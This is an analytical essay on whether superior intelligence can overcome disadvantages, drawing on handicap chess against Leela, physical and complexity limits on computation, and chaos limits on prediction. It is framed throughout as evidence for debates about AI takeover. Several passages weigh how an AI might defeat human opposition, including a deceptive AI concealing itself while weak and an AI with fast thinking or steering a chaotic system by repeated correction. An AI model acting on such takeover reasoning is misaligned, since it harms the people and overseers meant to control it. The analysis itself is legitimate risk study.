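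The results at knight odds show how much this specialisation mattered. Until late 2024, no grandmaster had ever lost an official knight-odds match at fifteen minutes a game plus ten seconds a move, according to Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*. The best any program had done was Komodo Dragon's three wins, eight draws and ten losses over three matches. Leela itself lost 3–7 to the grandmaster David Navara in March 2024. With a specialised network it then scored fourteen wins, two draws and two losses in an unofficial match against Aleksandr Lenderman, and beat Awonder Liang 9.5–4.5. (The Navara and Liang scores come from a Vietnamese news report, VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*.)

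In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, played Leela at knight odds, with three minutes each plus two seconds a move. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that Nakamura won the first game but no others, losing the match 14–2. He still did better than other players in the world's top fifty, who had scored 4 per cent in eighty games without a win.

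Nakamura then tried a larger handicap, a rook, at the same speed and lost 9.5–4.5. According to Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, he had expected the rook to make more of a difference and was surprised to lose at all. He drew with an extra queen in even faster games.

Slow games went better for the humans, but not as well as most chess players would have guessed. On 29 November 2025, strong Israeli players, most of them between 12 and 23 years old, played Leela for prize money at a Jerusalem chess club. They each had ninety minutes plus thirty seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed on a home computer running up to a dozen games at once. Of the 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that nobody won with an accuracy below 97 per cent on Lichess,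 the chess site that hosted the games, and that some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure is less remarkable than it seems, because Lichess bases accuracy on how far each move lowers a player's estimated chance of winning. Anyone who starts a rook ahead and stays ahead will score highly almost automatically. The losing scores are more informative, because they show how few mistakes it took to lose the advantage of a rook.

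In the largest public test so far, in March 2026, Leela played without its queen and its opponents played without a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over thirty consecutive blitz games. After some 300 games Leela was scoring over 86 per cent, and he allowed an extra second a move. Several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2700, eventually won the prize with a total score of 20–14, and the next best challenger lost 25–32. According to Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), beating Leela took more than seventy moves on average. The project opened its next challenge, at two-knight odds, on 21 March, and Kaufman expected that winning it would again take a player of about 2700 strength.

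From these games the project estimates how strong a person has to be to score half the points.

| Leela gives | Blitz, about three minutes each | Classical, ninety minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| a knight | beyond the world's top fifty | about 2600 |
| a rook | about 2900 | about 2400 |
| two knights | no estimate | about 2000 |
| a queen for a knight | about 2600 | no estimate |
| a queen | close to 2400 | no estimate |

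Kaufman runs the programs on his own computers and wrote most of these reports, so he is not a neutral source. But the games are public, and his reports include the programs' defeats. The individual estimates are less reliable. For example, the estimate for two knights is based on five games in Jerusalem, three of them against twelve- and thirteen-year-olds, and he used his own judgement to adjust the result upwards.

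The closest comparison with titotal's experiment is the Lc0 project's earliest queen-odds program, which used contempt alone. The project estimated its strength at about 1800 on Lichess's scale for rapid games. Titotal was rated 1600 on the same scale, so would be expected to score about 24 per cent against it. Titotal had scored 90 per cent against Stockfish playing without its queen. Titotal mentions no clock in those games, and a clock would have made them harder, but the difference still suggests that much of the apparent power of an extra queen came from Stockfish being poorly suited to playing without one.

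### Lost against perfect play, lost in practice

A chess position can be lost in two senses. It is *lost against perfect play* if the opponent has a way to win whatever we do. It is *lost in practice* if the opponent we are facing, with the time they have, would nearly always win. Nobody has proved that a player without a queen is lost against perfect play, but no strong player doubts it. Leela's results show that such a player can still be far from lost in practice.

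An ordinary engine chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply. When the engine is hopelessly behind, every move loses against the best reply, so this assumption gives it little basis for choosing between them. Suppose it has two moves. The first exchanges rooks, after which this opponent wins 95 games in 100 and draws the other five. The second sets a trap in which the opponent has one reply that wins immediately, but misses it and loses in 40 games out of 100. Both moves score nothing against a perfect player, but against this opponent the exchange averages 0.025 points a game and the trap 0.4.

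In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), a forum member asked Kaufman about a real case of this kind. Black could choose between a move that gave up a rook and one that allowed a checkmate beginning with a sacrifice. Kaufman preferred the second, even though getting checkmated is worse than losing a rook. He explained that any grandmaster would win with the rook, but even a grandmaster might miss the checkmate without a hint that it was there.

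The designers of most famous game-playing programs aim instead for an *equilibrium*, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit, however good. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes a program of this type for Fog of War chess, a variant in which players cannot see all of the opponent's pieces. In one position, the program can take a gamble that wins immediately at least half the time against any opponent. This is probably the best choice against a perfect opponent, but it may be far from the best against a weak one, whom the program would probably beat more often by playing a slower ending slightly behind in material. Playing for an equilibrium is safe, but it scores fewer points against weaker opponents than play that takes advantage of their mistakes.

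The search that the Leela project added in February 2025 addresses this problem. Leela normally chooses a move by growing a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. At Leela's turns the search mostly explores the moves that look best for Leela, and at the opponent's turns it mostly explores those that look best for the opponent. Once it finds the answer to a trap, it spends nearly all further effort on that answer, and the trap starts to look worthless. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes only how the search handles the opponent's turns. After a small fixed number of visits to such a position, the program freezes the proportions in which it has tried the replies. If six of the first ten visits went to a reply that falls into the trap, then about 60 per cent of later visits go there too, even after the search has found the right answer. The search can therefore keep improving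 Leela's own choices while still modelling an opponent who makes mistakes.

Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent. The ordinary search won 23 per cent of its games when it examined 100 positions per move and 35 per cent at 800, but only 25 per cent at 20,000, because its play began to resemble that of an engine in a normal game. The new search won 37, 58 and 82 per cent at the same settings. Against people on Lichess, it added about 150 rating points.

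Trickery only partly explains Leela's success. When a forum member suggested that its style worked only because humans keep falling for tactics, Kaufman replied that a player who is behind should avoid even exchanges against anybody, since being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. titotal applies the same arithmetic to the player who is ahead. Leela does need an opponent who makes mistakes, but that opponent need not be human. Kaufman added that Leela does about as well against a program that imitates a 2500 player as against a human rated 2500.

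In chess, intelligence seems to matter more when the position is complicated, whereas Hoel claims that it often matters less as games become more complex. Leela wins by keeping the position complicated, and the people who beat it simplified. Titotal exchanged pieces, the winners in Jerusalem aimed for simple endings, and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin won twice at knight odds by blocking the position with pawns. A complicated position helps whoever can see further ahead. Hoel is thinking of situations so chaotic that nobody can see ahead at all, and he may be right about those. But a person who has more resources than a cleverer opponent shouldn't count on complexity for protection.

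### Placing the threshold

These games show that skill can overcome a handicap only up to some threshold. Xiong won his match, five people beat Leela in Jerusalem, and nobody expects any program to win with a king and eight pawns. So titotal was right that Miles's maxim is false as a general rule.

People have misjudged the threshold in both directions. Anyone who took Miles's maxim literally would have expected Stockfish to win without its queen. Chess experts underestimated Leela. For decades they thought it obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer in a slow game, and Nakamura misjudged rook odds even after playing sixteen games at knight odds. The usual piece values are also a poor guide. They make two bishops worth only one point more than a rook, but titotal won half the games at two-bishop odds and 2 per cent at rook odds. Lc0 now estimates that at the start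 of the game a bishop is worth about 3.5 and a rook about 4, on a scale where a particular pawn counts as 1. That makes two bishops worth about 3 points more than a rook, which fits titotal's results much better.

These people knew the game intimately and had ratings and thousands of past results to rely on. Someone guessing how large a disadvantage a superintelligence could overcome has neither, and should give a much wider range than feels natural.

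A threshold measured against one strong agent also doesn't necessarily apply to another. By 2023, titotal had found that the way Stockfish chooses moves could not overcome an amateur's extra queen, but this left open whether greater chess skill could. Leela is close to Stockfish in general chess strength, and the outcome changed because people trained Leela for the handicap and for the kind of opponent it would meet.

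Leela's own thresholds are not final either. According to Lc0, the program treats every opponent as strong enough to score half the points at the given odds, so it often lets weak players draw by repeating moves. Its performance rating in Jerusalem was about 2321 overall but 2417 against the titled players, who tended to refuse such draws. A version that adjusted to each opponent would presumably do better against the weaker ones.

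### More time for the weaker side

Leela does much better in fast games. At rook odds, its performance rating was 2909 in blitz against players from the world's top fifty, and 2321 in Jerusalem, where each human had ninety minutes. Lc0 takes the difference of about 600 points as the value of the humans' extra time, which is slightly more than the usual estimate of 500 for ordinary chess. We shouldn't rely on the extra 100 points, because the young players in Jerusalem were probably stronger than their ratings. If they were 100 points stronger on average, Leela's performance there rises to about 2421 and the extra 100 points disappear. The rest of the difference is much too large to be explained by underrated players.

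Benjamin's match in January 2025 fits the same pattern. He was 60 years old and rated 2473, well below the grandmasters Leela was beating easily at knight odds in blitz. But he had an hour a game plus thirty seconds a move, and *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Naphth, 2025) records that Leela searched only 20,000 positions per move. Benjamin won narrowly, 4.5–3.5, with two wins, one loss and five draws. In the last game Leela drew from a losing ending, which a forum report, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, calls "a miracle draw".

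Extra time helps the side with more material because that side is already winning and only needs to avoid mistakes. It can use the time to notice traps, while a player who depends on those traps working gains much less. When we judge what a powerful agent could do, we therefore have to ask how long its opponents have to respond as well as how long the agent has to succeed. An AI that thinks fifty times as fast as its opponents puts them in something like the position of blitz players, unless events in the physical world slow both sides down.

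### What carries over from the board

The obvious objection is that chess thresholds can't be converted into numbers for real conflicts. A chess player can count material and look up ratings, but nobody knows what corresponds to a queen in a struggle between an AI and several governments. Titotal concedes the point and says that the real equivalent would have to be far greater than a 30 per cent advantage in people, since generals have often won while badly outnumbered.

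Some differences between chess and the world favour the cleverer side, and others favour its opponents. titotal acknowledges that secret information, new technology and the chance to turn allies against each other all help the cleverer side. But an AI that people discovered early might face all the world's armies while still relying on humans for its electricity, and titotal remarks that it's hard to outthink a missile on its way to your server farm. A reader answered that discovering the AI early is itself a contest of wits, and that a deceptive AI would not reveal itself while it was weak. Chess has no equivalent, because both players can see the handicap from the first move and know that a game has begun.

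The objection defeats any argument that applies the chess numbers directly to the world. We can't conclude that an AI with less than 30/39 of humanity's resources must lose because Stockfish did, or that it would win because Leela does. We can't even say whether the world is more like blitz or a classical game.

But a single counterexample refutes a general rule, even if it comes from a setting unlike the rest of the world. Stockfish didn't win at queen odds, so superior skill doesn't always win. Leela then showed that one superhuman player's failure doesn't rule out success for every other player, because it succeeded from the same position. At least for contests, neither side of the dispute can rely on its general rule, and both have to examine the particular starting position.

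## Which physical and mathematical limits bind every agent

The chess games could isolate the effect of skill because everyone agrees on which moves are legal. Outside chess, the limits come from physics and mathematics, and people often disagree about what these forbid. The speed of light clearly rules out the four-year voyage to Proxima Centauri. Other supposed limits sound as firm but rest partly on weaker grounds, such as an assumption about how engineers build computers.

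### Four questions about a claimed limit

When someone says that a limit rules out a feat, we can ask:

1. What exactly does the limit forbid?
2. Which law or theorem forbids it?
3. What else does the argument assume?
4. How far is present practice from the limit?

Power stations show how this works. *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* points out that any heat engine a superintelligence built would still be subject to Carnot's limit. An engine that takes in heat at temperature *T*ₕ and gives off waste heat at *T*c can turn at most

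1 − *T*c/*T*ₕ

of the heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 600°C and cooling water at 25°C that is 66 per cent. The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the total entropy (roughly, disorder) of an isolated system doesn't fall. It assumes that the device is a heat engine, so it doesn't apply to a fuel cell, which makes electricity directly from a chemical reaction.

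The best steam power stations already convert a little under half of their heat into electricity. Because of Carnot's limit, even a superintelligence couldn't get 50% more power from the same fuel at the same temperatures. The limit is informative because today's stations are so close to it. If they converted only a millionth of their heat, the limit would still hold, but we could learn almost nothing from it about what a better engineer could do.

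How far we can trust a limit depends on what supports it.

| Kind of limit | Example | How an agent might escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Well-tested physical law | Conservation of energy, light speed, the second law | Only if physicists are wrong about the law |
| Theorem | No straightedge-and-compass method divides every angle into three | The task doesn't meet the theorem's conditions |
| Limit based on a model of a device | The least energy a certain kind of wire needs to carry a bit | Someone builds a different device |
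| No known method | No one knows how to do it | Someone finds a method |

A theorem is in one way more certain than any law of physics, since no experiment can overturn it. I rank theorems lower here only as a guide to what agents can actually do, because people often apply them to tasks that don't meet their conditions. Wantzel proved that no one can trisect every angle with a compass and an unmarked straightedge, but anyone who puts two marks on the straightedge can do it. The limits that chaos places on forecasting also combine a mathematical result with assumptions, in this case about how well we can measure.

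### Landauer's bound

The physical limit that people mention most often in arguments about superintelligence concerns the energy cost of computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit, the unit of information that is either 0 or 1. Before the erasure the bit could have been in either state, and afterwards it is in a known one, so the memory has half as many possible states as before. The second law doesn't allow the total to shrink, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the memory loses. They gain it as heat, and the smallest possible amount is

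*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

At this bound, erasing a one-terabyte drive would release about 2 × 10⁻⁸ joules, roughly the energy a mosquito needs to rise by one millimetre. A device running on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain, could erase 20 ÷ (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits every second. A brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal about once every two seconds. The bound would therefore allow about 70 million erasures for every signal.

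An agent could also reduce the minimum energy set by Landauer's bound in several ways, such as computing somewhere colder or erasing less information. Cooling a computer on Earth gains nothing, because the refrigerator needs at least as much energy to pump out the heat as the colder computer saves, but deep space is already at about 3 kelvin, where the bound is a hundred times lower than at room temperature. The bound applies only to erasing information, so a *reversible* computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle do most of its work without erasing anything, though building a practical one is much harder.

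### The largest and fastest computers

In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how fast a computer of a given mass could possibly run. He started from the theorem that a quantum system with average energy *E* above its lowest state can change into a fully distinguishable state at most 2*E*/(π*ħ*) times a second, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. If we count each change as one operation and turn the computer's entire mass into usable energy through *E* = *mc*², a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would be a ball of plasma at roughly half a billion degrees. No engineer knows how to build anything like it, so the figure mainly shows how far existing machines are from the physical limit.

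In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, Roberts uses a different limit to argue against runaway intelligence, in which AI systems design better AI systems without end. He points out that these systems must run on hardware, which has mass. The mass of a pile of identical servers grows in proportion to their number *N*, but the pile's radius grows only as *N*^(1/3). A black hole's radius grows in proportion to its mass, so a large enough pile must become a black hole. For servers built around graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run, he estimates that this would happen at about 10³⁷ GPUs.

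The calculation is correct for servers in a single pile. With the weight and volume Roberts gives for a server, the pile would weigh about 150 million times as much as the Sun, and its own gravity would have crushed the servers long before it grew that large. An agent could avoid this by spreading its servers out, but turning the whole Earth into servers would yield only about 4 × 10²³ GPUs, less than a ten-trillionth of the number in the calculation.

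So this limit matters almost only as a refutation of the belief that computation could grow forever. Roberts more or less agrees. He thinks physical limits probably don't matter in practice to people who see AI as a new technology, even an extremely transformative one, but do matter to people who picture an infinitely powerful god. He also discusses limits of money and engineering, which would stop the growth much sooner. When he wrote, training a leading model needed a supercomputer costing about $100 million, and he thought even the entire world economy could pay for only about five more generations, each ten times as expensive. These estimates could affect real plans, but they depend on costs that a clever agent would try to reduce.

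### Is the brain already near the limit?

Landauer's bound was also central to a long dispute about how much better computers could be than brains. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. His reason was that nerve cells have to pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of their fibres before they can fire again. If he is right, hardware could be far more efficient than the brain.

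Jacob Cannell, who has worked on graphics programming and neural networks, disagreed. In *Brain Efficiency* he argued, in three main steps, that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

A switch that uses only Landauer's minimum energy, about 0.018 electronvolts at room temperature (an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), is wrong about half the time. Cannell calculated that an error rate of 1 per cent requires about 0.1 electronvolts and that reliable digital switching requires about 1 electronvolt.

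**Wiring.** He then treated a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and counted one such unit of energy for every tile a bit crosses. This gives about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per bit per millimetre, or about 10 femtojoules for weaker signals with error correction. Real chips fall in the same range. For the brain's wiring, the model gives 0.1 to 1 watt.

He assumed that a synapse performs something like a multiplication with 8-bit precision. The signal is analogue and made up of many separate charged particles, so it takes about 100,000 of them to reach that precision despite the noise. This adds 0.1 to 1 watt.

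Cannell put the brain's power use at about 10 watts, half the usual figure, and considered that close to these minimums. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* he used this result to argue against the scenario in which an AI rapidly redesigns itself to become vastly more efficient and then kills everyone. If the brain is already almost as efficient as possible, he reasoned, an AI that has just matched it has little room for such a large gain in efficiency.

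DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, accepted Landauer's bound but disputed the limits Cannell had added to it. A reliable switch may need a full electronvolt to hold a bit, but a suitable design can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. No physical law requires analogue multiplication, and DaemonicSigil estimated that the minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is below 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's synapse. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

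Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, which throw away the energy of each bit, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. He compared himself to someone who calculates that a planned bomb test won't ignite the atmosphere, without having to show that no future weapon could. That is a reasonable defence if the scenario involves an AI confined to today's hardware for its first few days, but it means he can no longer claim to have found a limit that binds every agent.

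The wiring step has problems even for ordinary metal wires. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), the physicist Steven Byrnes explained that transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a wire can carry a readable signal at about 0.7. Chip designers use the higher voltage for both because it is much simpler. The energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so this convenience costs a factor of

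(500/0.7)² ≈ 500,000.

Byrnes listed several devices that could close the gap, including tiny voltage converters and mechanical switches. He believed most were sound in principle but did not expect any to reach commercial chips soon.

Cannell's best evidence was that his model matched the energy use of real chips. Byrnes could get a similar number without any tiles. A typical wire on a chip stores charge like a small capacitor, with a capacitance *C* of at least 0.09 picofarads per millimetre. Charging it to 0.5 volts for every second bit takes ½*CV*² ≈ 11 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. On this account, the model's match with real chips is a coincidence, and their energy use reflects the voltage designers chose.

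*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) tested the tile model with a worked example on a coaxial cable that anyone can buy. One watt sent down 100 metres of this cable loses 0.906 watts as heat, and the cable can carry at most about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is therefore about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, roughly two hundred times less than Cannell's lower figure of 10. Cannell objected that he had been describing the fine wires inside chips and that working coaxial links use 1 to 5 femtojoules. Both points are fair, but even 5 femtojoules is below his lower figure. He later called his use of the word "fundamental" for the wire energy "regrettable".

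The prize in the title went to four critics, including Byrnes and DaemonicSigil, for their technical arguments. The organiser, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, described himself as a layman. He had given a talk on Cannell's view, but the exchange left him "much more skeptical" of it, and he judged the tile model probably invalid. He still found much of what Cannell said about design trade-offs sensible. His verdict doesn't settle the physics, but the critics' main point doesn't depend on it.

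Little of the conclusion comes from Landauer's law. The law sets a minimum of 0.018 electronvolts for an erasure, while Cannell's model requires a million electronvolts to send a bit one millimetre, which is over 50 million times as much. That entire factor comes from the reliability requirement and the tiles, so the conclusion depends on these assumptions. They may describe what engineers will build for many years, and commercial chips in 2026 still send ordinary voltages down ordinary wires. But they are limits on a method, so they belong in the third row of the table.

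Even if Cannell was right about the hardware, his limit is on efficiency, meaning how much thinking each watt can support, and an agent can also use more watts. One reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* suggested building a brain the size of a factory. Another recalled from the earlier discussion that a bird may use less energy per mile than a jet, but the jet is faster and carries more people. Cannell himself estimated that the world's future power supply could run up to a trillion brain-sized agents at the brain's efficiency, so his limit gives little reassurance about what they could do together.

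### What complexity theory proves

Other arguments rely on mathematics. The best-known example is the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 61 cities there are about 4 × 10⁸¹ possible round trips, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no computer will ever check them one by one.

Checking every trip is a poor method, however, and computer scientists want to know whether a fast one exists. They call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give fast methods for everything in NP, and most experts believe that no such methods exist. Nobody has proved this, so even the basic limit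 is conditional on P not being equal to NP.

An NP-hard problem may still be manageable for an agent, for three reasons. NP-hardness is about the worst cases, and the ones the agent actually meets may be easy. It is also about finding exact answers, when an approximate answer is usually good enough, such as a route that is nearly the shortest. Finally, it describes how the computing needed increases as problems get larger, whereas an agent usually has a particular problem of a particular size. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* (2025) notes that a single instance can't be computationally hard in the formal sense, since some fixed amount of computing solves it, though that amount may still be far more than anyone has available.

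The writer Ramez Naam used this kind of reasoning against an intelligence explosion. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, then an AI twice as intelligent as its makers can design one only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as them, which is 70 per cent of its own intelligence. Each generation would be less intelligent than the last. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, replies that the AI could match its own intelligence by copying itself. This reply does not refute Naam's more careful version, in which each further gain requires more computing than the one before. But that version implies a slowdown only if the agent's computing power stays fixed.

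Naam's argument does have a sound core. If the time a method needs doubles with every city we add, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more cities. Gwern therefore looks for ways to avoid the hard problem altogether, and lists seven:

- find that the proof is wrong or doesn't apply, for instance because it assumes an ordinary computer and the agent has a quantum one;
- use randomness and accept a small chance of error;
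- rely on typical cases being easier than the worst ones;
- write a specialised method for the kind of data that actually comes up;
- accept an approximate answer;
- change the problem, as warehouse owners do when they paint lines on the floor for robots that see poorly;
- solve other problems, which people would never attempt.

These work very well for the travelling salesman problem. Programs have found the exact shortest tour of 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the best possible. Gwern adds that the last small improvements can also be valuable. Shipping companies keep only a few per cent of revenue as profit, so one that removed a remaining 1 or 2 per cent of waste from its routes would have a major advantage over its rivals.

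Gwern claims that any one of the essay's objections destroys the argument from complexity. That is true of the argument that *all* interesting tasks are too hard for an AI to do much better than people. But most of the objections may fail for a particular task, and code-breaking is the clearest case. An approximate key is worthless, and cryptographers choose their problems so that typical cases are as hard as the worst. Code-breaking is also a rare case where Landauer's bound and a simple count of possibilities rule something out, because trying every possible 256-bit key, at one erased bit per key, would use over a trillion times the energy the Sun will give off in its lifetime.

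These limits rule out only brute force on a conventional computer at ordinary temperatures. An agent that could never guess the key might still read the message by other means. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency reads encrypted messages without solving the mathematics, by stealing keys, tampering with computers in the post and exploiting software faults.

A firmer barrier for ordinary computers may lie in quantum physics. In 2024 a Google quantum chip finished in minutes a task that would take the best conventional computers 10²⁵ years. Quantum Frontiers doesn't count this as a barrier to AI, because the task was to produce random-looking samples that nobody could check, so there was nothing to predict. A barrier would require a measurable quantity that a quantum computer can calculate and check but that ordinary computers can't calculate even in typical cases. Training data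 might not help ordinary computers predict such a quantity either. Google has since produced a first example on a quantum device, but physicists don't yet know how common such quantities are in nature. An agent with its own quantum computer could still calculate them.

### Protein structure

Naam also offered protein folding as an example of an exponentially difficult problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The number of shapes a chain could take grows exponentially with its length. In 1998 two groups proved that finding the lowest-energy fold is NP-hard even in a highly simplified model that treats each amino acid as a bead on a grid.

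There was always reason to doubt that this theorem settled the matter, because many real proteins fold in well under a second, and a cell doesn't solve NP-hard problems at that speed. The theorem covers every possible sequence, including ones that would never reach their lowest-energy shape, but evolution has mostly kept sequences that fold reliably.

In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered a competition in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and the organisers regarded scores near 90 as comparable to measurement. AlphaFold 2 used several of the workarounds on Gwern's list. It accepted approximate answers, specialised in natural proteins, and learnt from the many structures already measured instead of searching for the lowest-energy structure from first principles. DeepMind and its partners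 later published predictions for over 200 million proteins.

By 2026, biologists consider predicting the structure of an ordinary single protein chain largely solved in practice. Predictions are less dependable for proteins that switch between shapes, stretches with no fixed shape, and sequences with few known relatives. Predicting a chain's final shape also doesn't explain how the chain folds into it. AlphaFold's success doesn't contradict the 1998 proof, because AlphaFold doesn't solve the problem the proof describes.

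The same approach may not work for every hard problem in chemistry. Quantum Frontiers names two that remain open: the electronic structure of FeMoco, the cluster of atoms that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into a usable form, and the behaviour of a standard model of electrons on a two-dimensional grid. It suggests that the main obstacle for AI may be a lack of training data, which quantum computers might one day supply.

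### Forbidden or achievable

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch defends the much bolder view that every physical change is either forbidden by the laws of physics or achievable with the right knowledge. He argues that if no law forbade a change but nobody could bring it about, whatever they knew, then the fact that it never happened would be a testable regularity in nature. Such a regularity is itself a law of nature, so the change would have been forbidden after all.

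Deutsch's view is a strong argument against the common mistake of calling a feat impossible for any agent because nobody knows how to do it. We can ask which law forbids the feat. His view also explains why people so often overcome the limits in the last two rows of the table, because those limits describe what people know how to build, and knowledge can grow.

But the argument concerns what is possible, and people often use it to support claims about what an agent could reach. "Achievable" doesn't specify by when. Deutsch himself says that creating knowledge takes matter, energy and evidence, and an agent that lacks one of these has to get it first. Suppose a patient in a remote village will die within the hour without a certain drug, and the nearest supply is two days away. The patient will die even though no law of nature forbids curing the disease and the doctor knows exactly how to do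 it.

We could try to defend the stronger reading by including the starting position and the deadline in the description of the feat. The dichotomy then becomes true almost by definition, because a cure within the hour either is or isn't compatible with the laws of nature and the doctor's situation. But it also stops being useful, because we can't tell which from a list of laws. We would have to work out how fast the drug could travel, or whether the doctor could make the drug from what is in the village.

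The fifty-year voyage to Proxima Centauri also breaks no known law, so on Deutsch's view somebody with the right knowledge could make it. Whether an agent starting today could acquire that knowledge, build the craft and get it there within the fifty years depends on engines, materials and schedules.

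## Limits on what any agent can predict or infer

An agent planning the fifty-year voyage also has to know things like where the star will be and what lies along the way. Some people argue that no agent could know certain things in time, however well it reasoned. The Conversation's argument from chaos, for example, implies that prediction has a *ceiling*, a level of performance on a task that no amount of intelligence can exceed.

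Most adults can play tic-tac-toe as well as it can be played. Heninger and Johnson are more interested in tasks so hard that even a superintelligence would do badly at them. Their main candidate is predicting *chaotic* systems, in which any small uncertainty about the present grows exponentially with time.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) simplifies the pinball table to three round disks at the corners of a triangle. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres and is at least *L* = 5 centimetres from the others. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball bounces off a disk as light bounces off a mirror. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

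Suppose two balls travel side by side, a tiny distance *d* apart, and hit the same disk almost head-on. Because the disk is curved, they meet surfaces that differ in angle by *d*/*R*. Reflection doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of 2*d*/*R* to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them has grown to at least

(2*L*/*R*) × *d* = 5*d*.

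Hits further from the centre spread the balls even more. After *N* bounces they are at least 5^*N* × *d* apart. If *d* is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces they are at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 centimetres, apart. One ball could then hit the middle of a disk while the other missed it completely.

We can reverse the calculation to find how many bounces a player can predict, given how precisely they know the ball's starting position.

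| Starting position known to within | Bounces before the error reaches 2.4 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.4 |
| 0.0001 millimetres | 7.7 |
| 0.0000001 millimetres (an atom's width) | 12.0 |

Each row is a thousand times as precise as the one above it, but that adds only log 1000 / log 5 ≈ 4.3 predictable bounces. Greater intelligence doesn't help with the calculation, because the geometry is already easy.

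Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, whatever its simulations and equipment, but 12 is too low as a strict limit. He argues that nobody can place the ball more precisely than an atom's width, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which says that the more definite an object's position is, the less definite its velocity must be. For something as heavy as a pinball, though, the principle allows far greater precision. An 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second could have a starting uncertainty of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would make about 22 bounces predictable. On a real table, the jiggling of the atoms in the ball and the disks would spoil the prediction much earlier. Heninger's error hardly affects his conclusion, since ten million times the precision adds only ten bounces.

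We can't tell how soon prediction fails just from knowing that a system is chaotic. The solar system is chaotic, but a small uncertainty about the planets' orbits takes millions of years to grow severalfold, so we can ignore that growth for a fifty-year mission.

### Playing well without predicting far

Heninger uses pinball to argue that, in general, someone who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently well. Critics answered that expert pinball players do consistently well, and can keep a ball in play for hours.

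He had anticipated the point, noting that experts catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that will return it to them, and keep it away from the chaotic parts of the table. He thinks this confirms that nobody can master those parts, while his critics think it proves that a limit on how well players can predict the ball doesn't limit how well they can play.

The critics are right about what an agent could achieve. Even among the three disks, the limit applies only to a player who launches the ball and never touches it again. If the player could nudge the ball after every third bounce, an error that grows fivefold per bounce would grow 125-fold between nudges. To keep the ball within a centimetre of its intended path, the player would have to measure and correct its position to within about 0.08 millimetres. A good camera is precise enough for that, and the player could repeat the correction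 indefinitely without predicting more than three bounces ahead.

Chaos even reduces the size of the nudges needed, because small pushes, like small errors, have large effects in a chaotic system. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how tiny, well-timed corrections can hold such a system close to a chosen path.

The limit on prediction still applies to an agent that has to commit to a plan in advance. An admiral who sends out a fleet without radios can't correct its course, however good the plan was. An agent can get around the limit only if it can observe the system and intervene before the errors grow too large. Opponents can block or delay its observations and interventions, or counteract what it does. Chaos is therefore a good objection to any scenario in which an AI sets off a long chain of events and then just waits for the result, but it doesn't justify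 The Conversation's conclusion that a runaway AI would be harmless.

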